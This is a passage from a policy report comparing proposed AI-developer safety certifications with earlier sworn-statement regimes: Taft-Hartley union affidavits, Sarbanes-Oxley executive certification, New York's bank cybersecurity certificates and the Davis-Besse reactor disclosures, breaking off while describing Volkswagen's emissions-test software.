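The AI laws now in force do not go as far as requiring an oath, but Congress once required one from trade union officers. In 1947 it passed the Labor Management Relations Act, or Taft-Hartley Act, over President Harry Truman's veto. Section 9(h) required officers to swear each year that they were not Communists if their union wanted the government's help. They filed these affidavits with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that holds workplace elections and hears complaints against employers. Congress repealed the section in 1959, but courts were still ruling on false affidavits ten years later.

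### The oath and the cost of refusing it

An officer had to swear that he was not a member of the Communist Party or affiliated with it. He also had to swear that he did not believe in overthrowing the government "by force or by any illegal or unconstitutional methods", and that he did not belong to or support any organisation that did. A knowing lie was a crime under the federal false-statement law, now section 1001.

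According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Communications Assn. v. Douds* (1950), Congress wanted to prevent political strikes, meaning those that Communist union officers called to serve the Party rather than their members. Congressional committees looked most closely at a 1941 strike at the Allis-Chalmers plant in Milwaukee, which was making defence materials. Witnesses testified that the Party had ordered the strike to set off a wave of others in defence plants.

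No officer had to sign the affidavit, but if even one refused, the Board would not hold an election at the union's request or act on the union's complaints against an employer. The Board also left the union off the ballot when a rival sought an election, and the union could not make a contract that required all the workers to join.

Workers could therefore lose the Board's help because an official they had never met had not signed the affidavit. The Board found that Inland Steel had broken the law by refusing to bargain over pensions, but it postponed its order until the steelworkers' officers signed. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Postex Cotton Mills, Inc* (Judge Russell, 1950), the textile workers' own officers had signed, but the mill argued that the Board could not act because the officers of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the federation their union belonged to, had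 not. The Supreme Court accepted that argument from another textile company in 1951.

A strong union could manage without the Board. John L. Lewis, the president of the United Mine Workers, refused to sign the affidavit. In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Louisiana could not stop the union from picketing peacefully for recognition at a flooring company where most of the workers had signed union cards, even though the union had filed no affidavits.

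### Membership and belief

Only six of the U.S. Supreme Court's nine justices took part in *Douds*. Five of them upheld the oath about Party membership. The six split three to three on the oath about belief, which left the lower courts' judgments, and so the oath, in place. A month later, in *Osman v. Douds*, eight justices split four to four on the same point.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who would have upheld the whole section, weighed the harm of political strikes against the burden on union officers. A person who could not sign risked losing his union post, but he could still belong to the Party and argue for its ideas. Vinson also read the words about belief narrowly, so that they applied to someone who wanted to overthrow the government by force but not to someone who merely predicted its overthrow.

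The unions objected that words such as "affiliated" and "supports" were too vague to swear to. Vinson replied that the law punished only knowing lies, so nobody could go to prison for an honest interpretation. Justice Felix Frankfurter did not think this was enough, because officers had to swear about "unconstitutional" methods when the Court itself often decided what was unconstitutional by a single vote. A person who took oaths seriously might refuse to sign because he couldn't tell what this one covered, and Vinson's safeguard protected only people who had signed.

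Justice Robert Jackson accepted the membership oath because joining a party is an act, which a prosecutor can prove. If the government accused someone of lying about a belief he had never acted on, the jury could only guess at his thoughts. Jackson wrote that courts normally examine a person's state of mind only to judge an act, as when they ask whether a killing was deliberate. Vinson answered that juries infer beliefs from words and conduct every day, and that without such evidence no prosecution for a false affidavit could succeed.

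Justice Hugo Black dissented from the whole decision. He thought the First Amendment protected political beliefs and affiliations absolutely, and that the Court's reasoning would also let Congress bar Communists from political office or from earning a living. He wrote that informers found "rewards far more tempting than truth" wherever governments used test oaths, as they had against Huguenots in France and against Catholics and Quakers in England.

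Vinson conceded that an oath does little on its own. He asked whether Congress could make the president's bodyguards swear that they did not believe in assassinating him. He thought it could, but called it absurd to rely on the oath, since their screening was much more thorough and someone prepared to kill a president would not hesitate to sign a false affidavit.

### A false affidavit still counted

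The Board could check whether a union had filed its affidavits, but it could do little if it thought one was false. It sent some suspicious affidavits to the Justice Department, and the officers refused to tell a grand jury whether they had sworn the truth. The Board then ordered them to reaffirm their affidavits and to swear that they had not been Party members at any time since. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against the order because Congress had set a criminal penalty for lying and had given the Board no further powers.

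The Board had reason to ask about the time since filing. An officer swore only that he "is not" a member of the Communist Party, so he could resign one day and sign truthfully the next. In 1949 Maurice Travis, an officer of the International Union of Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers, announced that he was leaving the Party so that he could sign. An AI certificate stating only that monitoring "is in place" would leave the same gap, because a company could switch its monitoring on only on the day it signs. A statement covering every day since the last certificate would close that gap.

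The Board later concluded that Travis had sworn falsely and that the members had re-elected him knowing this. It declared the whole union out of compliance, so the union would have lost its access to the Board. In *Leedom v. International Union* (1956), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the criminal penalty against the officer was the only remedy for a false affidavit. The union kept its access, and the Board had to treat an affidavit it believed to be false as valid.

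This protected members whose officers had deceived them, but also members who had knowingly gone along with the lie. It left prosecutors to check the affidavits, and they had to prove a case beyond reasonable doubt.

If New York treated an AI developer's false disclosure statement as a failure to file one, the maximum penalty would rise to $1 million. The developer could similarly argue that the legislature had already set a penalty for false information, at $1,000 a day. *Leedom* would not bind a New York court interpreting a state law, but the same reasoning would apply. A legislature can avoid the problem by stating in the law that filing a false certificate counts as failing to file one.

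### What the prosecutions achieved

Clinton Jencks, president of a local branch of the Mine, Mill and Smelter Workers union, filed a non-communist affidavit on 28 April 1950. A jury convicted him of lying in it after hearing from two paid FBI informers, one of whom, Harvey Matusow, later said he had made up his testimony. In *Jencks v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice William Brennan, overturned the conviction because the government had refused to let the defence see the reports the informers had given the FBI at the time. The government then dropped the case.

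Prosecutors also won a conviction against Travis, but the Supreme Court overturned it in 1961 because the trial was held in the wrong place. He was tried in Colorado, where he had signed his affidavits, but the crime was filing them in Washington.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1966), the Court also overturned the jury convictions of six people for conspiring to use false affidavits to obtain the Board's services for Mine, Mill. It did so because the trial judge had denied the defence access to key witnesses' grand jury testimony. Congress had repealed the oath in 1959.

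The government did win two points in *Dennis*. The Court approved the conspiracy charge, which can cover people who help prepare a false affidavit without signing it. It also refused to consider the defendants' argument that section 9(h) was unconstitutional. They could have challenged the law openly, as the unions in *Douds* did, but they could not lie to get its benefits and then challenge it only after prosecutors caught them. In 1969 the Court applied this rule to Hugh Bryson, a former president of the marine cooks' union, and let his conviction for a false affidavit stand. The Court wrote that there were ways to challenge the government's right to ask questions, but "lying is not one of them". An AI developer that thinks a certification law is unconstitutional would be wise to challenge it in court before signing a certification.

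Supreme Court cases are not a fair sample, because they leave out officers who pleaded guilty or did not appeal. But these cases show how slow prosecution was and how easily it could fail, even against a union the government pursued for years. The threat of losing access to the Board probably changed more behaviour under Section 9(h) than the threat of prosecution did. The Court observed in *Douds* that union officers often had little choice but to renounce Communism or give up their posts.

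### Financial reports and a ban on Communists

In 1959, after Senate hearings on corruption in the unions, Congress replaced the oath with two parts of the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act. Ten years later, a lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress had apparently not been satisfied with its experience under section 9(h), which had required the oath.

Section 201 repealed the affidavit requirement and made every union file an annual financial report with the Secretary of Labor. The report lists the union's assets, debts and income, its officers' pay and any large loans to them. The president and treasurer, or equivalent officers, must sign it, and each signer is personally responsible for any statement he knows to be false. The original act allowed a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for a knowing falsehood. The union must keep the records behind the report for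 five years. Unions still file these reports, which the public can read, and a member with good reason can go to court to examine the books.

Section 504 barred Communists from union office more directly, by making it a crime to serve as a union officer while a member of the Communist Party or within five years of leaving it. A member could therefore no longer leave the Party one day and take union office the next.

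Archie Brown, a San Francisco longshoreman, had been an open Communist for more than 25 years when his local elected him to its executive board. A court sentenced him to six months in prison under section 504, although prosecutors did not claim that he had ever proposed a political strike or anything else illegal. In *United States v. Brown* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the section by five votes to four as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people or groups without a trial.

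Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that Congress could bar people from union office for acts or characteristics that made political strikes likely, as long as courts decided who fitted the description, but that it could not name the members of one party. He contrasted section 504 with a banking law that barred anyone working for a securities underwriter from also being a bank director, a conflict of interest that would tempt anybody. The Court had struck down similar measures after the Civil War, when Missouri required priests and Congress required lawyers to swear that they had not supported the rebellion.

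*Douds* had rejected the same objection to section 9(h) on the ground that the affidavits prevented future harm and did not punish past conduct. Warren rejected that distinction, pointing out that societies also imprison people to prevent future crimes. The Court did not have to rule on the affidavits, which were no longer required, but a similar oath about party membership would now be much harder to defend.

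### How far the comparison with AI goes

An officer of an AI company would mostly certify acts, which Jackson thought the government could properly ask about. It is also easier to prove whether a company ran a biology test in March than whether a man belonged to a secretive party in 1950. The government needed paid informers to make its case against Jencks, while a test normally leaves logs, messages and invoices. A former employee who comes forward can bring copies, so a prosecutor would depend less on that person's word.

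Some proposed certificates cover beliefs as well as acts. An officer who certifies that a model's remaining risk is acceptable is stating a belief, and a prosecutor could prove that statement false only from what the officer wrote or said at the time. Jackson's objection is weaker here because the officer's belief helps to determine whether releasing the model was responsible, much as intent matters in judging a killing. The belief is also a professional judgement about a product rather than a political conviction.

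Frankfurter's objection applies almost unchanged to SB 1047. The officer certifying compliance would have had to swear, among other things, that no "unreasonable risk" remained, and experts disagree about that phrase at least as much as judges do about the Constitution. A vague certificate can cause more trouble for companies that take it seriously than for those that don't. A careful officer might have refused to sign, even though an honest mistake would not have been perjury, while a careless one would have signed at once.

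After *Leedom*, a union officer who lied in an affidavit could go to prison, but his union faced no penalty. Current AI laws put the risk on the company instead. Under SB 53, a developer can owe $1 million for a lie, while the officer who wrote it owes nothing. One reason to spare the union was that its members were workers who might not have known about the lie. A company has a weaker claim to protection, because it chooses its executives, can order them to check their statements, and may profit if a false one gets a model to market sooner. A certification law could penalise both the company and the officer, as union officers are already personally responsible for the financial reports they sign.

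The two systems also press people to comply in different ways. A union that did not file lost a public service, which hurt weak unions most and the Mine Workers very little. If Congress made certification a condition of government contracts, a developer that sells mainly to consumers could refuse to file, as Lewis did. A fine for not filing is harder to avoid, and it spares third parties like the steelworkers, who were left without help when the Board postponed its order on their pensions. SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it came closer to the union system, because a developer that swore its model was harmless would have escaped most of the bill's other duties.

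The affidavits differ most from AI safety certificates in their purpose. Congress wanted to remove Communists from union office, and it learned very little from the affidavits themselves because every officer swore to the same text. The government would learn something new from each certificate that listed the tests a company ran and their results. A certificate containing only the statement "we complied with our framework" would be nearly as uninformative as the affidavits.

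Telling the truth also had different consequences for union officers than it would for AI executives. A Communist officer who refused to lie usually had to give up his post, so the officers with something to hide had the strongest reason to swear falsely. An AI executive who reports a skipped test might cost his company a fine, but the company can run the test and carry on. That would change if a law allowed a release only after an officer certified that the model had passed. A developer whose model had failed could not then release it without lying, and the government would have good reason to check the results itself.

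## Executives who certify accounts and cybersecurity

Since 2002 American executives have had to sign certificates that cover far more than the union affidavits did. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and on 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had disguised about $3.8 billion of expenses. Two days later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, ordered the heads of the largest ones to swear that their accounts were accurate.

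### The sworn statements of August 2002

The SEC's *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements* covered companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, and the final list had 947 names. The chief executive and chief financial officer of each company each had to file one of two sworn statements. In the first, which the SEC had written, the officer swore that, to the best of his knowledge, the latest annual report and later filings contained no untrue statement of a material fact and omitted nothing needed to keep them from being misleading. In the second, the officer described the facts that would make the first statement incorrect. Either way, he had to state whether the board's audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, had reviewed his statement.

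The SEC published the statements, so investors could see who had picked the second option. It also made hedging difficult by telling officers not to change the form at all and warning that leaving even one report off the list could move a statement into the second group.

The SEC needed no new law to demand sworn statements. It opened an investigation into the accounting of large companies and used its existing investigative power. The FTC could use section 6(b) on AI developers in much the same way.

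A week before the main deadline of 14 August, only 87 of the 704 companies due that day had filed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few Firms Rushing to Certify Results*. Most of the others then filed. CNN/Money's *SEC certification* (2002) named the energy company Dynegy and the cable company Adelphia among the few that could not certify. Adelphia's founder had been arrested three weeks earlier, so its failure to certify is unlikely to have surprised many investors.

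The SEC estimated that a response would take about 25 hours on average, far less than OpenAI spent searching its training logs. A response takes less time because a public company has already closed its books and had an auditor check them when its chief executive signs. OpenAI had no finished record of what its agents had done and had to build one.

### Sections 302 and 906

Congress made certification permanent, and extended it to all public companies, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 30 July 2002. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to each sign two overlapping certificates.

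Section 302 directed the SEC to require the longer certification in every annual and quarterly report. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the officer certifies that he has reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. He also certifies, again based on his knowledge, that the financial information "fairly" presents the company's condition and results "in all material respects".

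Those items alone would favor an officer who knew very little, a problem the rest of section 302 addresses. The signers must state that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed those controls so that material information reaches them from others in the company, and have evaluated the controls within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses, and about any fraud, however small, by employees with a significant role in the controls. Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) explains that the SEC's rules went on to require "disclosure controls and procedures", a system for getting the right facts into the filing.

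A clause like this would have mattered in the Medicare case, where by Kwon's account news of the breach had still not reached Altman weeks after the security team wrote it up. An officer who had certified that such news would reach him would have had to explain why it had not, even though he had not lied about the breach itself.

The SEC enforces Section 302, which has no criminal penalty of its own, through civil suits. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency can sue an officer for certifying a false report as well as for failing to certify.

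Section 906 is shorter and harsher. The officer certifies that the report "fully complies" with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. The certificate omits the qualifier "based on my knowledge", but the penalties apply only to an officer who knows that the report does not meet these standards. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, rising to $5 million and 20 years if the officer certifies the report "willfully".

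The difference between knowingly and willfully certifying a false report isn't obvious. Courts often take "willfully" to mean that the person also knew he was breaking the law. On that reading, the lower limits would apply to an officer who knew the report was wrong but did not realise that signing it was a crime. Neither tier covers carelessness. The section's title refers to a "failure" to certify, but its criminal penalties apply only to people who do certify.

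### Certificates from subordinates

The chief executive of a company with 50,000 employees cannot check its accounts personally, so many executives collect internal certificates before they sign. For example, a factory manager certifies the factory's sales and stock to the head of the division, who certifies the division's results to the chief financial officer. Neither section requires this, but it is a natural way for executives to meet their duty to ensure that information reaches them.

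With sub-certificates, the person who knows a fact signs for it. At an AI developer, the engineer who ran a biology test would sign for that test, the head of the safety team would sign that every promised test had such a signature, and the chief executive would rely on both. The first step might reveal the crashed test in the earlier example, because the engineer would be signing for a result he had never seen.

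The practice also gives a chief executive strong evidence that he acted in good faith, whether or not he did, because he can produce clean certificates from his subordinates. A subordinate who lies in a certificate has not made a statement to the government, so prosecutors have to find another way to charge him, for instance with helping to commit the fraud.

### Share prices and reported profits

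The 2002 order gave economists a natural experiment. If the sworn statements gave investors new information, share prices should have moved when companies filed or failed to file. Economists usually test this with an event study, in which they estimate how a share's price normally moves with the market and attribute any further movement on the day to the event.

*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies with the August deadline. It found no significant movement around the day of certification for companies that certified, or around 15 August for those that did not. Haslem's explanation, quoted in *FSU researcher* (Yeager, 2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". He concluded that certification imposes a cost without much benefit.

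Other studies of the same order found an effect. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports higher-than-expected stock returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle 2003) examined the 42 bank holding companies on the list, all of which certified in time. Their shares gained 0.3 to 0.6 percent more than expected on the day they certified. The gains came mainly from banks that certified before the deadline, and were larger at banks whose business is hard for outsiders to judge, such as those with more risky lending.

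Hirtle's result is more interesting for AI because frontier developers are among the most opaque companies. But she had only 42 banks, and her explanation required the opaque ones to have certified earliest, which she could not show. The null result is also weaker than Haslem suggested. If investors expected nearly every company to sign, share prices would not move when a company signed, even if the order had frightened some executives into checking their accounts properly.

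The accounts executives report are a better test of that than the prices investors pay. *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou, 2006) found that after the certification requirement, American companies recognised losses faster and made less use of the estimates that managers can adjust to raise reported profits. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, 2008) found a similar fall in such adjustments. But it also found that companies turned to methods that improve their figures without making the accounts false, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward.

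In both studies, the effect of certification is hard to separate from other changes at the time. Sarbanes-Oxley also created a new regulator for auditors, and the Enron scandal had given executives reason to be careful even without a certification requirement.

India allows a somewhat cleaner comparison, because its Companies Act of 2013 required certification of annual accounts but not quarterly ones. When managers inflate profits such as 1.98 billion rupees to 2 billion, too many reported profits have a zero as their second digit and too few have a nine. Annual profits showed this pattern before the act. Afterwards it was no longer statistically detectable in annual profits, but quarterly profits did not improve. The act also brought other reforms, and annual accounts get a full audit, so certification may not explain all of the improvement.

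*Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that certified their accounts voluntarily were less likely to inflate their earnings. Honest companies may have been more willing to certify, so this is weak evidence about the effects of a legal requirement.

Taken together, the studies make it fairly likely that reporting became more careful after 2002. Nobody has been able to determine how much of that change came from the signature.

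### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was among the companies that certified their accounts on 14 August 2002. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, swore that the annual report for 2001 contained no untrue statement of a material fact. The SEC later alleged that the report had overstated pre-tax profit by at least 4,700 percent.

Scrushy became the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. Fifteen former HealthSouth employees had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, including all five of the company's past chief financial officers, who testified against him. The defence argued that they had hidden the fraud from Scrushy and were blaming him to get lighter sentences. On 28 June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

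No one doubted that Scrushy had signed the certificate or that the fraud had happened. The jury had to decide what he knew, which the certificate could not show. In a 2009 civil case, where the plaintiffs only had to show that their account was more likely true than not, an Alabama judge found him responsible and ordered him to pay the company nearly $2.9 billion.

The certificate had more effect on one of his subordinates, Weston Smith, who was chief financial officer in August 2002. Smith testified that he had at first refused to sign. He gave in, left the post soon afterwards, and eventually reported the fraud to the authorities. He pleaded guilty to crimes that included a false certification and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. An honest certificate from him would have exposed the fraud seven months earlier.

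Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since, partly because they rarely need it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, securities fraud carries up to 25 years in prison and requires no certificate, so a prosecutor who can prove that an officer knew the accounts were false can usually bring a heavier charge. AI safety has no equivalent general crime, so a prosecutor who could prove that an executive had lied about a biology test would depend much more on the certificate or on section 1001.

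### New York's certificates for banks and insurers

New York's Department of Financial Services, which will also receive developers' filings under the RAISE Act, has run two certification schemes. The first, Part 504, covers the software banks use to detect money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions. In December 2015 the department proposed that each bank's chief compliance officer certify every year that the software met its requirements. An officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could face criminal penalties.

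The word "incorrect" alarmed the banks because it seemed to threaten people who had made honest mistakes. Compliance officers also pointed out that they rarely control the budget for the systems they would be vouching for. The department's final rule, published in June 2016, dropped the criminal clause. It let the board of directors certify instead of a single officer, added "to the best of" the signer's knowledge, and required only that systems be "reasonably designed" for their purpose. California's legislators made a similar retreat over SB 1047 eight years later. Neither change made lying legal. New York, for example, already punishes anyone who knowingly files a false document with a public office.

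The second scheme, Part 500, took effect in March 2017 and covers cybersecurity at banks, insurers and other companies the department licenses. It sets specific requirements, including regular risk assessments, a chief information security officer, notice of serious incidents within 72 hours, and multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Each company had to certify every year that it complied.

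At first the form had no other box to tick. The department's position was that a company could not certify unless it met every requirement that applied to it, so a company that had missed one had to choose between filing nothing, which the department would notice, and signing something untrue. Some signed:

- National Securities, a brokerage firm, paid $3 million in April 2021. It had certified its compliance for 2019 without having multi-factor authentication fully in place.
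- Carnival, the cruise line, which held New York licences to sell insurance, paid $5 million in June 2022 after four security incidents. The department found that its certificates for three successive years had been improper.
- Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million in August 2022, partly because it should not have filed its 2019 certificates under either Part 500 or Part 504.

The companies paid these penalties, which covered the underlying failings as well as the certificates, so it is impossible to tell how much was for the false statements alone. All three cases settled, and the department did not have to prove to a jury that anybody had lied. It could show that a required control was missing on the date of the certificate, which is a far easier case to make than the one against Scrushy.

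The department learned of problems at National Securities and Carnival through breach reports, and its examiners found Robinhood's during a routine inspection. DIGIT, the new AI office, has no comparable staff of examiners who regularly inspect developers' systems.

In November 2023 the department added an option for companies to report noncompliance. From the following April, a company could either certify that it had "materially complied" during the previous year or file an acknowledgment that it had not. An acknowledgment must identify each section the company failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and either give a timetable for fixing the problems or confirm that the company has already fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer both sign, and the company must keep the supporting documents for five years.

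The SEC gave executives the same choice in 2002. A company that files an acknowledgment can still be fined for the missing control, so a cautious lawyer may well advise against giving the regulator a list of failings. But an officer who discovers a gap in March no longer has to hide it to file in April. The department generally keeps these filings confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many companies acknowledge failings.

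### A Sarbanes-Oxley Act for AI

Several people have proposed applying the approach of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to AI. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that AI developers resemble public companies before the Enron scandal because they know much more than outsiders, they profit from looking good, and nobody independent has to check their claims. It proposes copying the act's personal certification, independent audits, oversight body and internal controls. It also proposes to stop companies from shifting blame onto an AI system by claiming that the system is a legal person.

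The White House accord of September 2026 borrows much of this structure. It calls for an internal team to check that a company's controls work, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. But it does not require executives to sign a certification or penalize them for a false one, which were the parts of Sarbanes-Oxley that executives feared.

The accord also sets no standard for assessments. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments and would gain from a requirement to buy them, points out that it does not define who may assess a developer or what independence means. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments with "vastly different levels of rigor" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Certificates have the same problem. Two chief executives could truthfully swear that their companies had tested a model for help with biological weapons, even if one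 company had only asked it fifty multiple-choice questions and the other had spent months working with specialists.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this is the main obstacle. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis 2026), he asks what AI inspectors would be "inspecting against". Accounting already had standards before Sarbanes-Oxley. When an officer certifies revenue, detailed rules determine when a sale counts, and a second accountant can check whether the officer applied them correctly. These rules took a long time to develop. The profession founded an international standards committee in 1973, but its board did not become independent of the industry until 2001, under pressure from the SEC. Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, outside the government, because the president can now dismiss the head of nearly any federal agency.

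The objection is a good one against certificates that a model is "safe" or that its risks are acceptable, but it is weaker against certification in general. Even accounting leaves a lot to judgement, such as how many of a bank's loans will go bad, and the SEC said in 2002 that "fairly presents" meant more than following the accounting rules. HealthSouth's executives got into trouble for making numbers up, not over a fine point of accounting theory.

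Part 500 is the closer precedent. Cybersecurity had no counterpart to accounting standards in 2017, and experts still can't certify that a bank will not be hacked. The department instead listed things a bank must do and asked whether it had done them. It could check, for example, whether National Securities had multi-factor authentication. A regulator could draw up a similar list for AI developers now, while a standards board spent years on the harder questions, but a company that had done everything on the list might still release a dangerous model.

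The list would need frequent revision. An essay in Lawfare argues that a framework designed for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial changes for GPT-4, which came out less than three years later. New York took more than six years to make its major revision of Part 500. Tying the certificate to each developer's own framework would keep it current without new legislation, but it would also let the developer decide what it has to certify.

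Someone also has to keep the evidence behind a certificate. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, contends that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. An officer who signs in April for a test in January needs a record from January, and so does anyone who later wants to prove the officer wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that audits depend on transparency rules that make companies state significant claims. A detailed certificate could supply those claims for an auditor to check one at a time.

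The timing of financial certification is harder to adapt to AI. Investors who learn that a company's accounts were false can sue, and the company can restate its profits. Lawfare's essay argues that the harms AI companies warn about may be irreversible and impossible to compensate, so action has to come before they happen. A quarterly certificate on the Sarbanes-Oxley model would often arrive after a model was in use, so the law would have to require the signature before release for tests of the most serious dangers.

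## False safety statements about reactors, cars and aircraft

Regulators of reactors, cars and aircraft already require companies to state safety facts before a machine may run or go on sale. Volkswagen, Boeing and the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio made statements that were false or left out important facts, and their regulators gave approvals that they would otherwise have refused or made stricter.

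### Davis-Besse and the reactor lid

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Section 50.54(f) of its regulations lets it demand written statements under oath or affirmation to help it decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence. The NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Collection of Information Under Oath or Affirmation* explains that it may do so when its staff identify a potential safety problem at one or more plants. The NRC says the oath is mainly meant to make signers more aware of their legal duty to tell the truth. A senior officer, such as the vice president in charge of the site, signs before a notary. A separate rule, *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*, requires whatever a plant tells the agency to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", whether or not anyone swears to it.

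In 2001 a plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through the reactor's lid. Pressure inside the reactor could blow out a nozzle cracked in this way, leaving a hole through which coolant could escape. On 3 August the NRC told operators of similar reactors to describe their inspections over the previous four years, including anything that had blocked the inspectors' view. Operators of high-risk plants had to justify running past 31 December if they did not plan to inspect their nozzles by then.

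Davis-Besse was a high-risk plant, and its operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to delay shutting it down until the spring refuelling. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company expected a January shutdown to last 45 days instead of 34 and to cost more in replacement power.

The company sent the NRC five letters that autumn. A draft of the first, attached to an email from Cook (2001) in *Serial 2731 8-23-01 Prasoon's comments and resolution*, has a space for a vice president, Guy Campbell, to certify that the contents were true "to the best of my knowledge, information and belief". The employees who had written or reviewed each letter were also meant to sign a "green sheet", much like the sub-certificates that executives collect before they certify accounts. Prasoon Goyal, the engineer who had overseen the 1996 inspection,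 questioned drafts that claimed 95 and then 90 percent of the nozzles had been inspected. He thought the letter overstated how thorough the inspections had been and was uncomfortable signing the green sheet, but he signed. These details come from a federal appeals court's opinion that the NRC (2010) attached to a later filing.

The lid had 69 nozzles. Engineers could see them only by pushing a camera through small holes around the edge, and deposits of boric acid from the coolant hid many of them. An expert who went through the inspection tapes for the prosecution counted far fewer visible nozzles than the company had claimed:

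| Inspection | Nozzles the company said it had viewed | Nozzles visible on tape | Nozzles visible well enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

The 1996 figure was the most harmful because the company based a risk analysis on it. The company reasoned that if the lid had no leaks in May 1996, no crack could have started before then, and the worst crack would have needed seven and a half years to become dangerous, so the reactor was safe until late 2003. The result was worthless because the inspection it relied on had missed too much of the lid.

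Part of the deception was showing the NRC selected evidence. David Geisen, the plant's design engineering manager, wrote captions that called a set of photographs "representative", although the tapes showed much more acid. On 8 November he played parts of the tapes to NRC staff. Allen Hiser, one of the staff, testified that Geisen had jumped between sections of the 1996 tape and had not shown the 2000 tape, which he said was "even worse". Geisen testified that he had played the 1996 tape in full. When Hiser went through the same tapes the following year, he saw "a lot more boron than we had expected". The NRC could have discovered the problem in November 2001 by asking for the tapes and watching them without the company's help. The random samples in the EU's Model Reports are meant to prevent this kind of selection.

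The NRC let the plant run until 16 February 2002. During the inspection that followed, workers found five cracked nozzles. They also found a hole the size of a football in the lid, but only because one of the nozzles moved. Acid had eaten through the lid's carbon steel, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining to hold in the coolant. This damage was worse than the cracking the NRC had asked about.

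In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, then its largest, nearly all of it for running the reactor with a leak. Its *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) proposed only $120,000 for the willfully false answers, the legal maximum for a single violation. The following January the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. An official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) said the sum reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. A penalty that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent if a company thinks it has a fair chance of not getting caught.

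Prosecutors did not charge Campbell. They charged Geisen, the engineer Andrew Siemaszko and the contractor Rodney Cook, mainly under section 1001, the general law on false statements. One jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three of five counts, and Siemaszko was convicted on three counts at a separate trial. Goyal and three other employees signed deferred prosecution agreements.

Geisen argued that he had relied in good faith on the inspectors. The judge told the jury that it could convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but not if he had merely been careless. By his own account, Geisen had written the captions from memory of earlier conversations, without asking any of the inspectors. The trial judge called it "a close case". According to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008), his sentence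 included four months of home confinement and three years of probation.

The NRC had also banned Geisen from the industry for five years, but its licensing board set the ban aside, and the NRC (2010) upheld the board's decision. According to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015), his conviction did not settle the agency's case under its rule against deliberate misconduct, because the jury had not specified whether he knew the statements were false or had avoided finding out. A legislature that wants regulators and prosecutors to act on the same false certificate should give them the same knowledge standard.

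### Volkswagen's genuine test results

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. California requires its own approval. The company runs the emissions tests itself, on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. It reports the results and must also describe any software that makes the emission controls work differently in different conditions.

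From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen did not tell regulators about software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software monitored signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the car ran its emission controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and some models then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen sold more than half a million of these cars in the United States and about 11 million worldwide.

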